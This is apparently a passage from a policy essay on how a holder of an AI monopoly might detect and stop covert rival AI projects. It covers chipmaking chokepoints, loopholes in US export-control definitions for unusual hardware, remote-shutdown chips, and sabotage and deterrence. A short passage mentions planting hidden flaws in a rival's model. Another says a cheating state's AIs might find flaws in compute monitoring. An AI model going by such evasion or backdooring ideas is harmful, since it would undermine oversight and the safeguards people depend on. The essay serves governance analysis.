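Five DUV machines a year may also be more than enough. If each wafer needs 40 passes through an immersion machine, a machine that handles 200 wafers an hour and runs 80 per cent of the time could process about 35,000 wafers a year. Even a Chinese machine a tenth as productive could process 3,500, more than twice as many as the cluster needs.

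For anyone building a covert chip factory, the number of different tools required is a bigger obstacle than the number of wafers. Even a tiny factory needs at least one of nearly every kind of machine, along with spare parts, very pure chemicals and experienced engineers. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a covert factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today and probably for some years. It expects one to become feasible as the compute threshold falls, but to remain easier to find than the data centre it supplies. The factory's purchases and staff may be easier to detect than the data centre's, but perhaps not its power use. The paper suggests tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips.

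A state with large factories of its own could more easily divert some of their output. If China reaches 100,000 wafers a month, 1,600 wafers will be about 0.13 per cent of a year's production, and the holder would need people or devices inside the factories to notice that they were missing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests locking manufacturing equipment so that it can produce only an approved design, unless a representative of an international body authorises a change. A holder could keep that authority for itself. But *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique protects a factory well enough against tampering, and a state that resented the holder would be tampering with machines in its own country.

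### Other ways to print a chip

Controlling ASML won't help against a rival that doesn't need EUV light. Canon has sold a nanoimprint machine since 2023, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it. Canon says the machine can make features fine enough for 5nm-class chips, but manufacturers have been slow to adopt it, partly because of defects. An American start-up, Substrate, announced in 2025 that it was developing lithography with X-rays from a particle accelerator. Electron beams can draw extremely fine patterns but are far too slow for mass production.

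A covert project could tolerate a slow or wasteful method more easily than a company could, because it needs only a few thousand wafers and doesn't have to make a profit. But a new lithography machine would replace only one of the kinds of tool a chip factory needs. Japanese engineers have developed a complete set of small machines that make chips on half-inch wafers without a clean room. The circuits are much too coarse for a modern AI chip, but the machines show that a chip factory doesn't have to be enormous.

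### How uranium enrichment became easier to hide

Uranium enrichment is a worrying precedent for the holder of an AI monopoly. The US enriched uranium for its early weapons partly by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The main diffusion building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered about 44 acres and used a huge amount of electricity. Anyone who assumed in 1945 that enrichment would always need such a plant would have expected enrichment to be easy to monitor.

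Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it, need about a fiftieth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion does and fit in much smaller buildings. The Soviet Union was using them on an industrial scale by the 1960s. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, took designs home, and Pakistan was enriching uranium with them by the early 1980s. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran built a plant for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain at Fordow, and Western governments exposed it in 2009.

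A great power took less than twenty years to replace the conspicuous method of enriching uranium with centrifuges, and a much poorer country took less than forty to use them too. The US and its allies tried to keep centrifuge designs secret, but one employee of a contractor defeated that effort. The Shenzhen prototype suggests that former ASML engineers can also spread the company's knowledge.

Each generation of chip factories has so far been larger, more expensive and more dependent on a few suppliers, because companies compete to make the best chips. By contrast, the uranium needed for a simple bomb hasn't changed since 1945, so every improvement in enrichment has made a bomb easier to build. A rival that needs only a fixed amount of compute is in a similar position to a bomb builder, and could use the chip industry's progress to make an old chip in a smaller factory. A rival that has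 to match the monopoly holder's newest AI would need much better chips, so the comparison with uranium is less worrying.

### Staying generations ahead

A holder that owned ASML, TSMC and the memory makers could do far more than today's export controls. Rhodium Group found that, as of early 2025, Japan and the Netherlands still allowed their companies to service machines in Chinese factories. The companies argued that leaving would make China independent sooner and stop them from seeing how it used the machines. A holder could withdraw the engineers and spare parts anyway, and existing machines would gradually fail. The holder could also license every factory, which Astral Codex Ten considers easier than regulating drug factories because there are fewer chip factories and they belong to bigger companies.

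But cutting a country off gives it a reason to develop its own supply. Chan believes that export controls have slowed China's AI in the near term but are unlikely to stop it in the long run, and may even speed up its chip development. Industry observers cited in another *Global Times* article, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), call the shift to domestic chips irreversible. State media are likely to take that view regardless, but Nvidia's lost market share supports it. A holder that sold cheap computing to everyone might face fewer rival factories, since companies would have little commercial reason to build them. But governments that feared dependence might still pay for them.

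AI could also help rivals copy faster, by designing optics, searching for the causes of faults or replacing experienced engineers. It can't much shorten the three months a wafer spends in the factory, but it could help rivals learn more from each wafer. The holder could use its better AI to improve its own chips. That would keep the holder ahead, but it wouldn't stop a rival from reaching the level the holder had ten years earlier. The holder may also run out of new chip generations, because circuits can't shrink for ever. If chips stopped improving, every rival that kept working would eventually catch up.

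Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins their proposed agreement, builds up a chip industry and then leaves. If monitoring production proved impractical, they would consider banning all new AI chips, which would still require checking that factories made only other kinds of chips. A monopoly holder could also impose such a ban, but it would have to stop making new AI chips itself or accept that its own factories would remain a target for spies.

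### Ten, thirty and a hundred years

Chipmaking chokepoints have not lasted long. The American firm GCA led the market for advanced lithography machines around 1980, then Nikon did, and ASML overtook Nikon in the early 2000s. Thirty years ago there was no commercial EUV machine, HBM or AI packaging to control. These changes happened under ordinary competition, and a holder with force at its disposal might preserve its position for longer. If it relied only on secrecy and export controls, a reasonable guess would be:

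| Chokepoint | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | China may have a few working ones; smaller countries probably have none | Any large state that keeps trying probably has them | Probably widespread or obsolete |
| Leading-edge manufacture | The holder is still ahead, but more countries can make 7nm-class chips | The lead depends on whether chips are still improving | Little reason to expect a lead |
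| High-bandwidth memory | China probably makes its own | Several states make it | Probably widespread or obsolete |
| Advanced packaging | China probably does it at scale | Several states do it | Probably widespread or obsolete |

AI Futures' proposed US-China deal depends on controlling the chip supply from 2029 until about 2040. An online summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, says the plan assumes that untrackable compute will become feasible after ten years. This seems to combine two different estimates. AI Futures thinks a covert project would need a decade or more to gain a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten, in the article the summary is based on, warns that dangerous AI might one day need only a university department's hardware, and allows "a few decades" before that becomes pressing. Neither estimate is about how long it takes to copy a chip factory.

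The first estimate is quite uncertain. In the blog post *Plan A*, Larsen (2026), who helped write the plan, estimates that AI's rapid self-improvement would be six times slower (range 3.5 to 8) with a tenth of the compute. If that rule extends to the project beneath a dam, which has about 1/200 as much compute as outside researchers, the project would progress about 60 times more slowly, and work that took the others two months would take it ten years. Larsen's range gives three to twenty years. The estimate also assumes that the project gains few new chips. If it started with 500,000 H100-equivalents, a covert factory making 1,000 wafers a month could double the project's stock in about four years.

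"A few decades" is plausible only if algorithms improve slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the $500 million of chips that a rival needs today would cost about $400,000 in twenty years, even with no improvement in algorithms. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, the cost would fall that far in about five years. A monopoly holder could delay the fall in prices by refusing to sell better chips, but it would have less control over algorithms.

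Both estimates also assume that China and the US control their own factories and let each other's inspectors in. AI Futures wants the deal to last only until people can build superintelligence safely. A monopolist would have to gain control of the Chinese factories that already make several hundred thousand H100-equivalents a year before it could count on even ten years.

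## Computing hardware other than GPUs

A registry of AI chips and control over advanced factories both depend on knowing which chips matter. Today's rules define an AI chip mainly by its operations per second, how fast it reads its memory and the type of product it is. A machine that computed differently could train dangerous AI and still fall outside the definition. If an older factory could make such a machine, the monopoly holder might not notice it until someone used it.

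### How US rules define an AI chip

US export controls define advanced chips in detail. The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives each chip a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800 (989 × 16). The strictest category covers chips that score at least 4,800. To make it harder to avoid the limit by selling smaller chips, it also covers chips that score at least 1,600 and have at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. A second category covers some chips with fewer points per square millimetre, but none that score below 1,600.

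The definition covers chips with "digital processing units" and names many types besides GPUs, including in-memory processors and reprogrammable chips. It excludes chips that score below 4,800 and were not designed or marketed for data centres. The density test counts only the area of silicon with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface and are typical of processes of about 16 nanometres or smaller. A chip made entirely with older, flat transistors has no such area, so only the plain score clearly applies to it.

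Factories must also presume that a chip made on a 16-nanometre or newer process is an AI chip until someone shows otherwise, for example by showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule on renting narrowed the ways some designers can rebut this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also limited data centres serving Chinese companies to a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

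The rules also limit memory speed. They cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. In January 2026, the speed of a processor's own memory also became a test for sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply to sell China chips that score below 21,000 and read DRAM, the usual kind of separate memory, at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. A chip that keeps its data in another kind of memory would score zero on the DRAM test, however fast that memory was.

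Separate entries cover some unusual machines. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online text of the regulations, lists "neural computers" and "optical computers" by type, whatever their speed. It defines neural computers as those whose hardware can adjust its own connections as data arrives. Analogue computers come under the AI chip rules only if they contain a chip that already meets the digital definition.

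### Ordinary processors and reprogrammable chips

A central processing unit (CPU) can run any program, including AI training, but it is slower than a GPU at AI because it devotes less of its silicon to multiplication. In 2022 Chinese researchers showed that a new Sunway supercomputer, built from China's own many-core processors, could train very large models at about 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. At that speed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a little over three years.

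Each Sunway processor scores only about 880 under the US formula, so none would count as an AI chip. But the machine reportedly draws around 35 megawatts, more than ten times what H100s would need for the same work. FLOP is still a sensible measure here, and a holder that counted the total for each computer instead of judging each chip would detect the machine.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange after buying them. Intel's Stratix 10 NX, designed for AI, performs up to 143 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a fourteenth of an H100's rate. It scores about 1,140, below every threshold. FPGAs can be efficient at a narrow task, but the circuits that make them adjustable use space and energy, so they are a poor choice for a large training run. Fast FPGAs also need much the same factories as GPUs, so controlling those factories would restrict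 them even if the definition excluded them.

### Analogue in-memory computing

Digital chips use much of their energy moving numbers between memory and processor. An analogue in-memory chip avoids this by storing each of a model's weights as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. When the chip applies a voltage V to a device with conductance G, the current is GV, so the device has multiplied two numbers. Currents from many devices join in one wire, which adds them:

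I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

This is the main calculation in a neural network. Some designs use memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. *Alternative Paradigms of Computation* (2021) compares memristors to biological neurons.

In 2023 IBM researchers demonstrated an analogue chip with 35 million memory devices. Five of these chips held most of a speech-recognition model, and each performed up to 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt, about four times an H100's peak efficiency at 8 bits. The American start-up Mythic has made an analogue chip that performs up to 25 trillion operations a second on 3 or 4 watts, using a 40-nanometre process that factories have had since about 2008.

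Both chips run models that have already been trained. Training is harder because it changes every weight thousands of times, and analogue devices change unevenly and wear out. A Tsinghua University team trained models on a memristor chip in 2023, but the models were far smaller than a modern language model.

Counting FLOP makes less sense for analogue chips. You can count the multiplications, but they are noisy and have no definite bit length, which the performance score in US export rules depends on. The rules name in-memory processors but still require digital processing units, so it isn't clear how the score would apply to a chip that multiplies in analogue.

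### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain. In most of them, artificial neurons send each other brief pulses, called spikes, and a neuron that receives none uses little energy. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that thresholds in FLOP don't work for such chips, because their computation depends on how many spikes occur and not on a steady stream of arithmetic. Some of the chips also keep learning while in use, so an inspector can't separate training from inference.

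Kashif and colleagues cite two measurements of energy efficiency. In the first, Intel's Loihi 2 used about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while a GPU used 10 to 30 millijoules, at least 4,000 times as much. However, the task is so small that it leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused. In the second, which is more relevant to modern AI, sixteen of IBM's NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion parameters and produced about 73 times as many tokens (pieces of text) per joule as an H100.

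That comparison is unfair to the H100 because it was serving one request at a time, while the NorthPole cards were serving 28 and using lower-precision numbers. A GPU doing this work spends most of its time fetching the model from memory, so it can serve 28 requests for little more energy than one. If the H100's output had risen 28-fold at the same power, NorthPole's advantage would have been about 2.6-fold. NorthPole also can't train models. Each card has only 192 megabytes of main memory on the chip, so a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would need at least 2,600 cards.

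NorthPole shows how a useful AI chip can escape the rules, although its operations can be counted because it performs ordinary digital arithmetic. Based on IBM's published design, it scores about 1,700, or about 2 points per square millimetre, a density too low for either category. It has 22 billion transistors, fewer than the 30 billion that would give a factory reason to remain suspicious. It reads its memory at 13,000 gigabytes a second, twice the January limit, but the limit doesn't apply because the memory isn't DRAM.

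Large spiking models have so far relied on GPUs for training. In 2025, Chinese researchers announced spiking-style language models with up to 76 billion parameters, which they trained on GPUs from the Chinese firm MetaX. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2.6 kilowatts. Loihi 2 and NorthPole need fairly advanced factories, but the German-British SpiNNaker2 uses a less advanced 22-nanometre process with flat transistors.

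### Optical processors

An optical processor represents numbers as the brightness or phase of light. The chip multiplies by dimming a beam or making beams interfere, and adds by collecting several beams on one detector. Light passes through quickly and loses little energy, but it is poorly suited to storing numbers and to the non-linear steps between a neural network's layers. Most designs therefore turn the signal back into electricity after each multiplication, which uses energy.

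In 2025 the American company Lightmatter described an optical processor that ran standard image and language models. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, which is roughly 60 per cent of an H100's peak performance per watt. Its US score would be about 1,050. In 2024 Tsinghua researchers claimed 160 trillion operations a second per watt for a more specialised optical chip. They have also trained image classifiers with light, but these were far smaller than frontier models.

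FLOP is a usable measure for an optical chip that does a known number of multiplications, as Lightmatter's does, but less useful for a device that produces its answer by passing light once through a fixed pattern. The electronics around the optical parts benefit from an advanced factory. The optical parts don't need one, because features a few nanometres wide are too small to be useful for light with a wavelength of more than a micrometre. The US definition of an optical computer requires "directly coupled optical devices", so a design that repeatedly converts light into electricity may not qualify.

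### Thermodynamic chips and quantum computers

Thermodynamic chips, also called probabilistic chips, use the random electrical noise that other chips suppress. Their basic circuit flips between 0 and 1 with odds that the user can set. When many such circuits influence one another, their pattern of flips becomes a random sample from a chosen distribution, which is useful for AI models that generate images. In 2025 the American start-up Extropic estimated, from a simulation of a very small task, that its design could generate simple pictures of clothing with about 1/10,000 of the energy a GPU would use. The chips use ordinary transistors, and older factories could probably make them. Their work is more naturally measured in random samples than in FLOPs.

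Quantum computers use qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. For some problems, such as breaking certain codes, they need far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. Nobody has shown such an advantage for training a large language model, and loading the training data would itself be slow. In 2025, a Chinese team used a 72-qubit machine to help fine-tune a model with a billion parameters, but ordinary computers did much of the work.

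US rules judge quantum computers by their qubits and error rates, not by FLOP. The rules cover a machine with 100 to 199 qubits, for example, only if its error rate is 0.1 per cent or less. Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, announced in 2024, had an error rate of at least 0.14 per cent. The rules exclude quantum annealers, which solve optimisation problems by a different method. Controlling GPU factories wouldn't stop either kind, because small specialised workshops can make qubit chips. However, many designs need unusual refrigerators, which the holder could track. The refrigerators can draw tens of kilowatts, so comparisons between a quantum computer and a GPU are meaningless until both can do the same AI task.

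### What would slip through

The holder of a monopoly should worry most about hardware that neither today's definitions nor control of advanced factories would catch:

| Hardware | Would today's US definitions catch it? | Would controlling advanced factories catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs | Only the most powerful, if at all | Mostly |
| Reprogrammable chips | Named, but many score too low | Mostly |
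| Analogue in-memory chips | Unclear | No |
| Neuromorphic chips | Those that learn in hardware; NorthPole escapes | Some |
| Optical processors | Some, depending on the design | Only the supporting electronics |
| Thermodynamic chips | Probably not | Probably not |
| Quantum computers | The best ones, but not annealers | No |

Analogue and thermodynamic chips are the hardest to monitor, followed closely by optical processors. But no one has publicly trained a model close to the frontier on any of the three. The hardware that can already do large-scale training is mostly digital, and must still be made in factories that the monopoly holder could watch.

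### A chip a hundred times as efficient

Suppose a 40-nanometre factory could make a chip that trains AI with a hundredth of an H100's energy. A rival's site would then need only 0.25 megawatts, about as much as 250 homes use, instead of today's 25 megawatts, and monitors could no longer detect it by its power use.

The definition might not cover the chip either. A digital version as fast as an H100 would score 15,800 and count as an AI chip, but one a tenth as fast would score 1,580, just under the lowest limit, and a rival could use 160,000 of them. The new limit on data centres wouldn't help, because it counts only chips that the rules already cover. An analogue version might have no score.

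At 60 chips per wafer, making 160,000 of these chips would take about 2,700 wafers, which is about two days' output for a factory making 40,000 wafers a month. Many countries have such factories, which make chips for cars and appliances, so the holder would have to inspect all of them instead of a few advanced ones.

Such a chip doesn't seem impossible. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second on 20 watts, it is about 35 times as efficient as an H100. But if multiplication takes 80 per cent of a machine's energy, making it 100 times as efficient cuts the total only 4.8-fold, because memory and communication still use as much as before. For a hundredfold gain in training, the chip would have to make those more efficient too.

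The holder could build the same chip and stay ahead, but that doesn't help if the rival only has to reach the absolute threshold.

### Rewriting the definition in time

The holder can respond by changing its definitions, as governments already do. The first US definition of export-controlled chips, from October 2022, depended partly on how fast chips exchanged data. Nvidia then made versions with slower connections for China, and the US replaced the test a year later (Federal Register, 2023). Nvidia next designed the H20, which scored 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 but had faster memory than the H100. The US did not require an export licence for it until April 2025.

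*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends letting regulators revise thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act. A monopoly holder could act even faster, or replace FLOP with a broader, practical test that covers any machine able to do as much AI training as a given number of H100s, however it works. Kashif and colleagues suggest measuring energy per answer, and the share of a chip's connections that change over time, which would show whether it was learning. Both measurements require access to the machine, so they are of little use against one the holder doesn't know exists.

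A broad definition lets the holder act once it learns of a new kind of chip, but doesn't tell it when to look. The number of chips that escape is roughly

monthly output × (months to notice + months to respond)

If one older factory made 1,000 wafers of the imagined chip a month, its monthly output would be equivalent to 6,000 H100s. Taking a year to change the definition would let through the equivalent of 72,000, enough for more than four of today's 16,000-chip clusters, and the change wouldn't recover chips already made.

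Regulators were slow to see the importance of GPUs. In 2012 researchers used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the current boom. The US introduced controls on AI chips ten years later. An older rule on powerful computers, still in force, counts only calculations with 64-bit numbers, so a single H100 falls below the rule's limit even though it is very fast at the 16-bit arithmetic used in AI.

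A holder that looked for new hardware would probably do better. It could read papers and patents, follow start-ups, buy their chips and test them on real training runs. A new kind of chip also needs software and years of engineering, which should leave signs. But the warning might be short. Google began using its first TPU, which could only run models, in 2015, and introduced one that could train them in 2017.

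The warning might also disappear once the monopoly began. Companies publish results like NorthPole's partly to attract customers and researchers, but a state developing a chip to escape the holder's control would have good reason to keep it secret. The holder would then need its own laboratories working on each alternative to find out what was possible before a rival did. It would have little public research to start from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI through its hardware, does not systematically cover neuromorphic, optical or quantum machines, and reports that optical and quantum machines have received less attention from governance researchers.

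## Stopping a project once it is found

A holder may find a covert project in good time and still fail to stop it. The chance that a project escapes is

q = 1 − (chance of finding it in time × chance of stopping it once found)

If the holder finds 99.9 per cent of projects in time but stops only 90 per cent of those it finds, q is about 10 per cent, a hundred times what it would be if the holder stopped every project it found. North Korea, for example, got the bomb although American analysts had spotted its reactor years earlier.

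The holder has roughly five ways to stop a project. The ratings are rough judgements:

| Means | Speed | Reliability | Works against | Main cost when used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order | Hours | High | Companies under the holder's laws | Lost business, and staff who leave |
| Sanctions and chip embargoes | Months to years | Low once the rival has its chips | States and firms that depend on trade | Lost trade on both sides |
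| Remote shutdown | Seconds to weeks | Unproven against a state | Owners of chips with the feature | Lost computing, and customers who look elsewhere |
| Sabotage | Hours, after long preparation | Good for delay, poor for a permanent stop | Almost anyone the holder can infiltrate | Retaliation, and a way in that may not work twice |
| Armed attack | Hours to weeks | High against known sites above ground | States that can't hit back hard | Deaths and possibly war |

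### An order to a company

At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access them (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The company disabled both models for everyone, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown shortly after midnight. The government had also moved quickly. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

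Anthropic obeyed the order even though it disagreed with it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that the government was reacting to a minor way around the model's safeguards, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. The government lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The reversal suggests that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar models remain available, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). A monopoly holder would find such a restriction easier to sustain because it would have no competitors.

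The order took two products off the market, but Anthropic kept the weights and its computers. Ending a project is harder because the monopoly holder would also have to seal the data centre and secure every copy of the model. With its own police and courts, it could probably do so within days.

Even a successful order has drawbacks. Kahn notes that investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and that the order could make them less keen to buy its shares. He also reports that Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. For a monopolist, that could be the most damaging result, because it would give rivals the people they need.

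### Sanctions and chip embargoes

A foreign government can ignore the holder's orders, so the holder has to pressure it some other way. Scher and colleagues would impose economic sanctions on countries that resist their proposed agreement, but would also offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

An embargo works best if it starts years in advance and keeps a rival from getting enough chips. It does little to stop a training run that has already started. If 10 per cent of chips break each year, a rival with 16,000 H100s would lose only about 800 in 180 days. Sanctions can still punish the rival, but a government may accept the punishment, as North Korea did when it tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006 after decades of American sanctions.

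### Chips that need permission to run

A manufacturer could design chips to stop working unless the monopoly holder regularly renews their permission to run. Each chip would store a key for checking the holder's digital signature. The holder would regularly send each chip a signed message containing its identity and an expiry date, and the chip would stop if no new message arrived by that date. This is more robust than a shutdown command, which a rival could block by disconnecting the chip, because a disconnected chip would still stop when its permission expired.

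The expiry date limits how long a project can continue after the holder decides to stop it. For a rival with 16,000 H100s, an extra month is a sixth of the 180-day run. But a rival with 500,000 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in six days, so monthly permission might let it finish. Daily permission would protect the holder much better against rivals, but a one-day fault in the holder's system could then switch off permitted data centres worldwide.

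Remote shutdown doesn't work on chips already in use that lack the feature, or on chips that a rival makes itself. An owner might also secretly disable the feature, and the holder would find out only when it tried a shutdown. Anyone who stole the holder's signing key could renew their own permission indefinitely.

### Sabotage

Saboteurs can corrupt a training run, damage equipment or cut a site's power, but the rival can usually repair the damage. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a version saved before the attack. The paper also notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11 per cent of a rival's chips, a 180-day run would take 202 days.

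The essay's author had also taken part in exercises in which players acted out a race between the US and China. Both sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never halted them.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes a subtler kind of sabotage. The monopoly holder could plant hidden flaws in a rival's model, or merely claim to have done so, and the rival might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes. That could protect the holder even if the rival finished training.

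Delaying a rival's project is useful if it gives the monopoly holder time to try something else. If the holder has only sabotage, it must keep finding new ways in as the rival closes the old ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists whether repeated sabotage is viable as an open question, and a permanent monopoly might depend on the answer.

### Armed attack

Data centres are easy to damage. On 1 March 2026, during the war with the US and Israel, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and the power supply, and that the water used to put out fires did further damage. An attacker can disable a large cluster by hitting its transformers, generators or cooling equipment. Underground halls and air defences help,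 but are expensive and may not withstand repeated attacks by cheap drones. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quotes a warning that a $5,000 drone could take out a $20 billion facility. The holder's own data centres would be just as vulnerable to these attacks.

An attack can delay a project by years without destroying all of its chips. If a rival had spread 16,000 H100s evenly over 100 buildings and the holder destroyed 95 of the buildings, the remaining 800 chips would need about ten years for a training run that the full set could finish in about six months. But the holder must first know where the buildings are, and an attack on them won't destroy copies of the weights that someone has already taken elsewhere.

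The rival may also start again. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq began secret enrichment work about a year later. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and nor did Iran when the US and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. Nobody has bombed the nuclear sites of North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.

### Threatening sabotage

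The holder would be better off if the threat of attack were enough to stop a project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. A rival would start with covert sabotage. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. States that feared this would hold back, and could use their own threats to demand inspections.

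MIRI objects that nobody has defined a threshold for attack that rivals could see a state crossing. Hendrycks has suggested the point at which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. But companies automate research gradually, and each step may look too minor to justify an attack. Inspections would help a state judge when to attack, but it would first need a credible threat to get them. MIRI also doubts that a mere delay would deter a state that hoped to dominate the world or feared that someone else would. To deter such a state, its rivals might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make war more likely.

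Delaney breaks the doctrine down into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true. He takes the US as the leader and China as the rival:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone builds superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The US backs down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

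Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. He is more hopeful than MIRI that an unclear line can deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, and that uncertainty still deters it. China could also begin with small attacks, which would show the US where the line was before anyone fired a missile.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the doctrine works only if leaders already believe in it. It also predicts that the arrangement will be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that powerful states will want to sabotage a threatening project whatever anyone recommends, and that the right measures could turn that desire into stable deterrence.

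A monopolist could avoid some of MIRI's objections by enforcing limits at a much earlier stage. MIRI suggests policing chip factories or large clusters, where a violation is easier to see than a change in how a company does research.

### Data centres as hostages

AI Futures wants the US and China to make their new data centres easy for each other to destroy, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the US would build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that either country could destroy the other's data centres without bombing the other's territory or, ideally, killing anyone. Each country's chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the other. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending messages and destroy that country's data centres.

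*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by the research organisation Forethought in July 2026, raises three objections. The "tinder" is the huge stock of chips that would build up while the deal held back better software. AI Futures' figures imply about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much in 2040. Forethought estimates that each tenfold increase makes AI's rapid self-improvement about five times faster, so a process that would take a year with the compute of 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

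Forethought's first worry is that detection could take days, and the process might be over by then. A country that broke the deal could use millions of expert-level AIs to find flaws in the monitoring, and could copy its model weights and methods to a safe place before losing its data centres.

Destroying the data centres could also take too long. The country might already have disabled the shutdown feature in its chips, and could fly in troops to defend the sites. If a third AI power, such as Europe, put some of its data centres within reach of the US and the rest within reach of China, the US would have to trust China to destroy the ones within its reach.

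Forethought worries most that leaders would refuse to order an attack on a country that broke the deal. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking, but here it would protect the country that cheated. If the US broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or join the race and keep them. To stop the US from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots. The US could do the same to China, and both countries would lose most of their physical economies.

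China would also end up further behind. In AI Futures' scenario, the US has a little under twice as much compute as China in 2040. If both lost their new data centres, they would be left with chips stored from before the deal, and the US would have ten times as many of those. Forethought suggests highly reliable AI could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. Forethought is sympathetic to the overall plan but leans towards limiting hardware growth instead.

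Other critics focus on the politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan gives each side the means to destroy the other's compute but doesn't explain how the two sides would make decisions together. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own and would bargain over them.

### Without rivals that can hit back

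Both doctrines need at least two powers that can hurt each other. A monopolist wants to be the only one with advanced AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage that kind of bid. While those rivals can still reach its data centres, the doctrine works against the monopolist. Once they can't, deterrence ends and the monopolist is policing the world.

A holder could impose a one-sided version of AI Futures' arrangement, keeping its own data centres safe at home and everyone else's within its reach. This would make Forethought's third objection much weaker, because the holder could destroy a rival's compute without losing any of its own, but the other two objections would remain. Any country with the power to refuse such terms would do so, and that includes every nuclear-armed country.

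### Disarming a nuclear power

Nine states have nuclear weapons. If one of them runs a covert project and ignores orders and sanctions, the holder can try sabotage, but an open attack could bring nuclear retaliation against its own cities. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. A state that thinks it is about to lose its independence permanently may also be more willing than usual to use its nuclear weapons.

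To attack safely, the holder would have to find and disable nearly all the rival's warheads, including those on submarines and mobile launchers, before the rival could fire them. It would also need defences against any that survived. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence might fail at this. The rival can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, which rules out many cyberattacks. He also considers using tiny drones to block missile launchers, but expects such schemes would probably leave dozens of warheads working.

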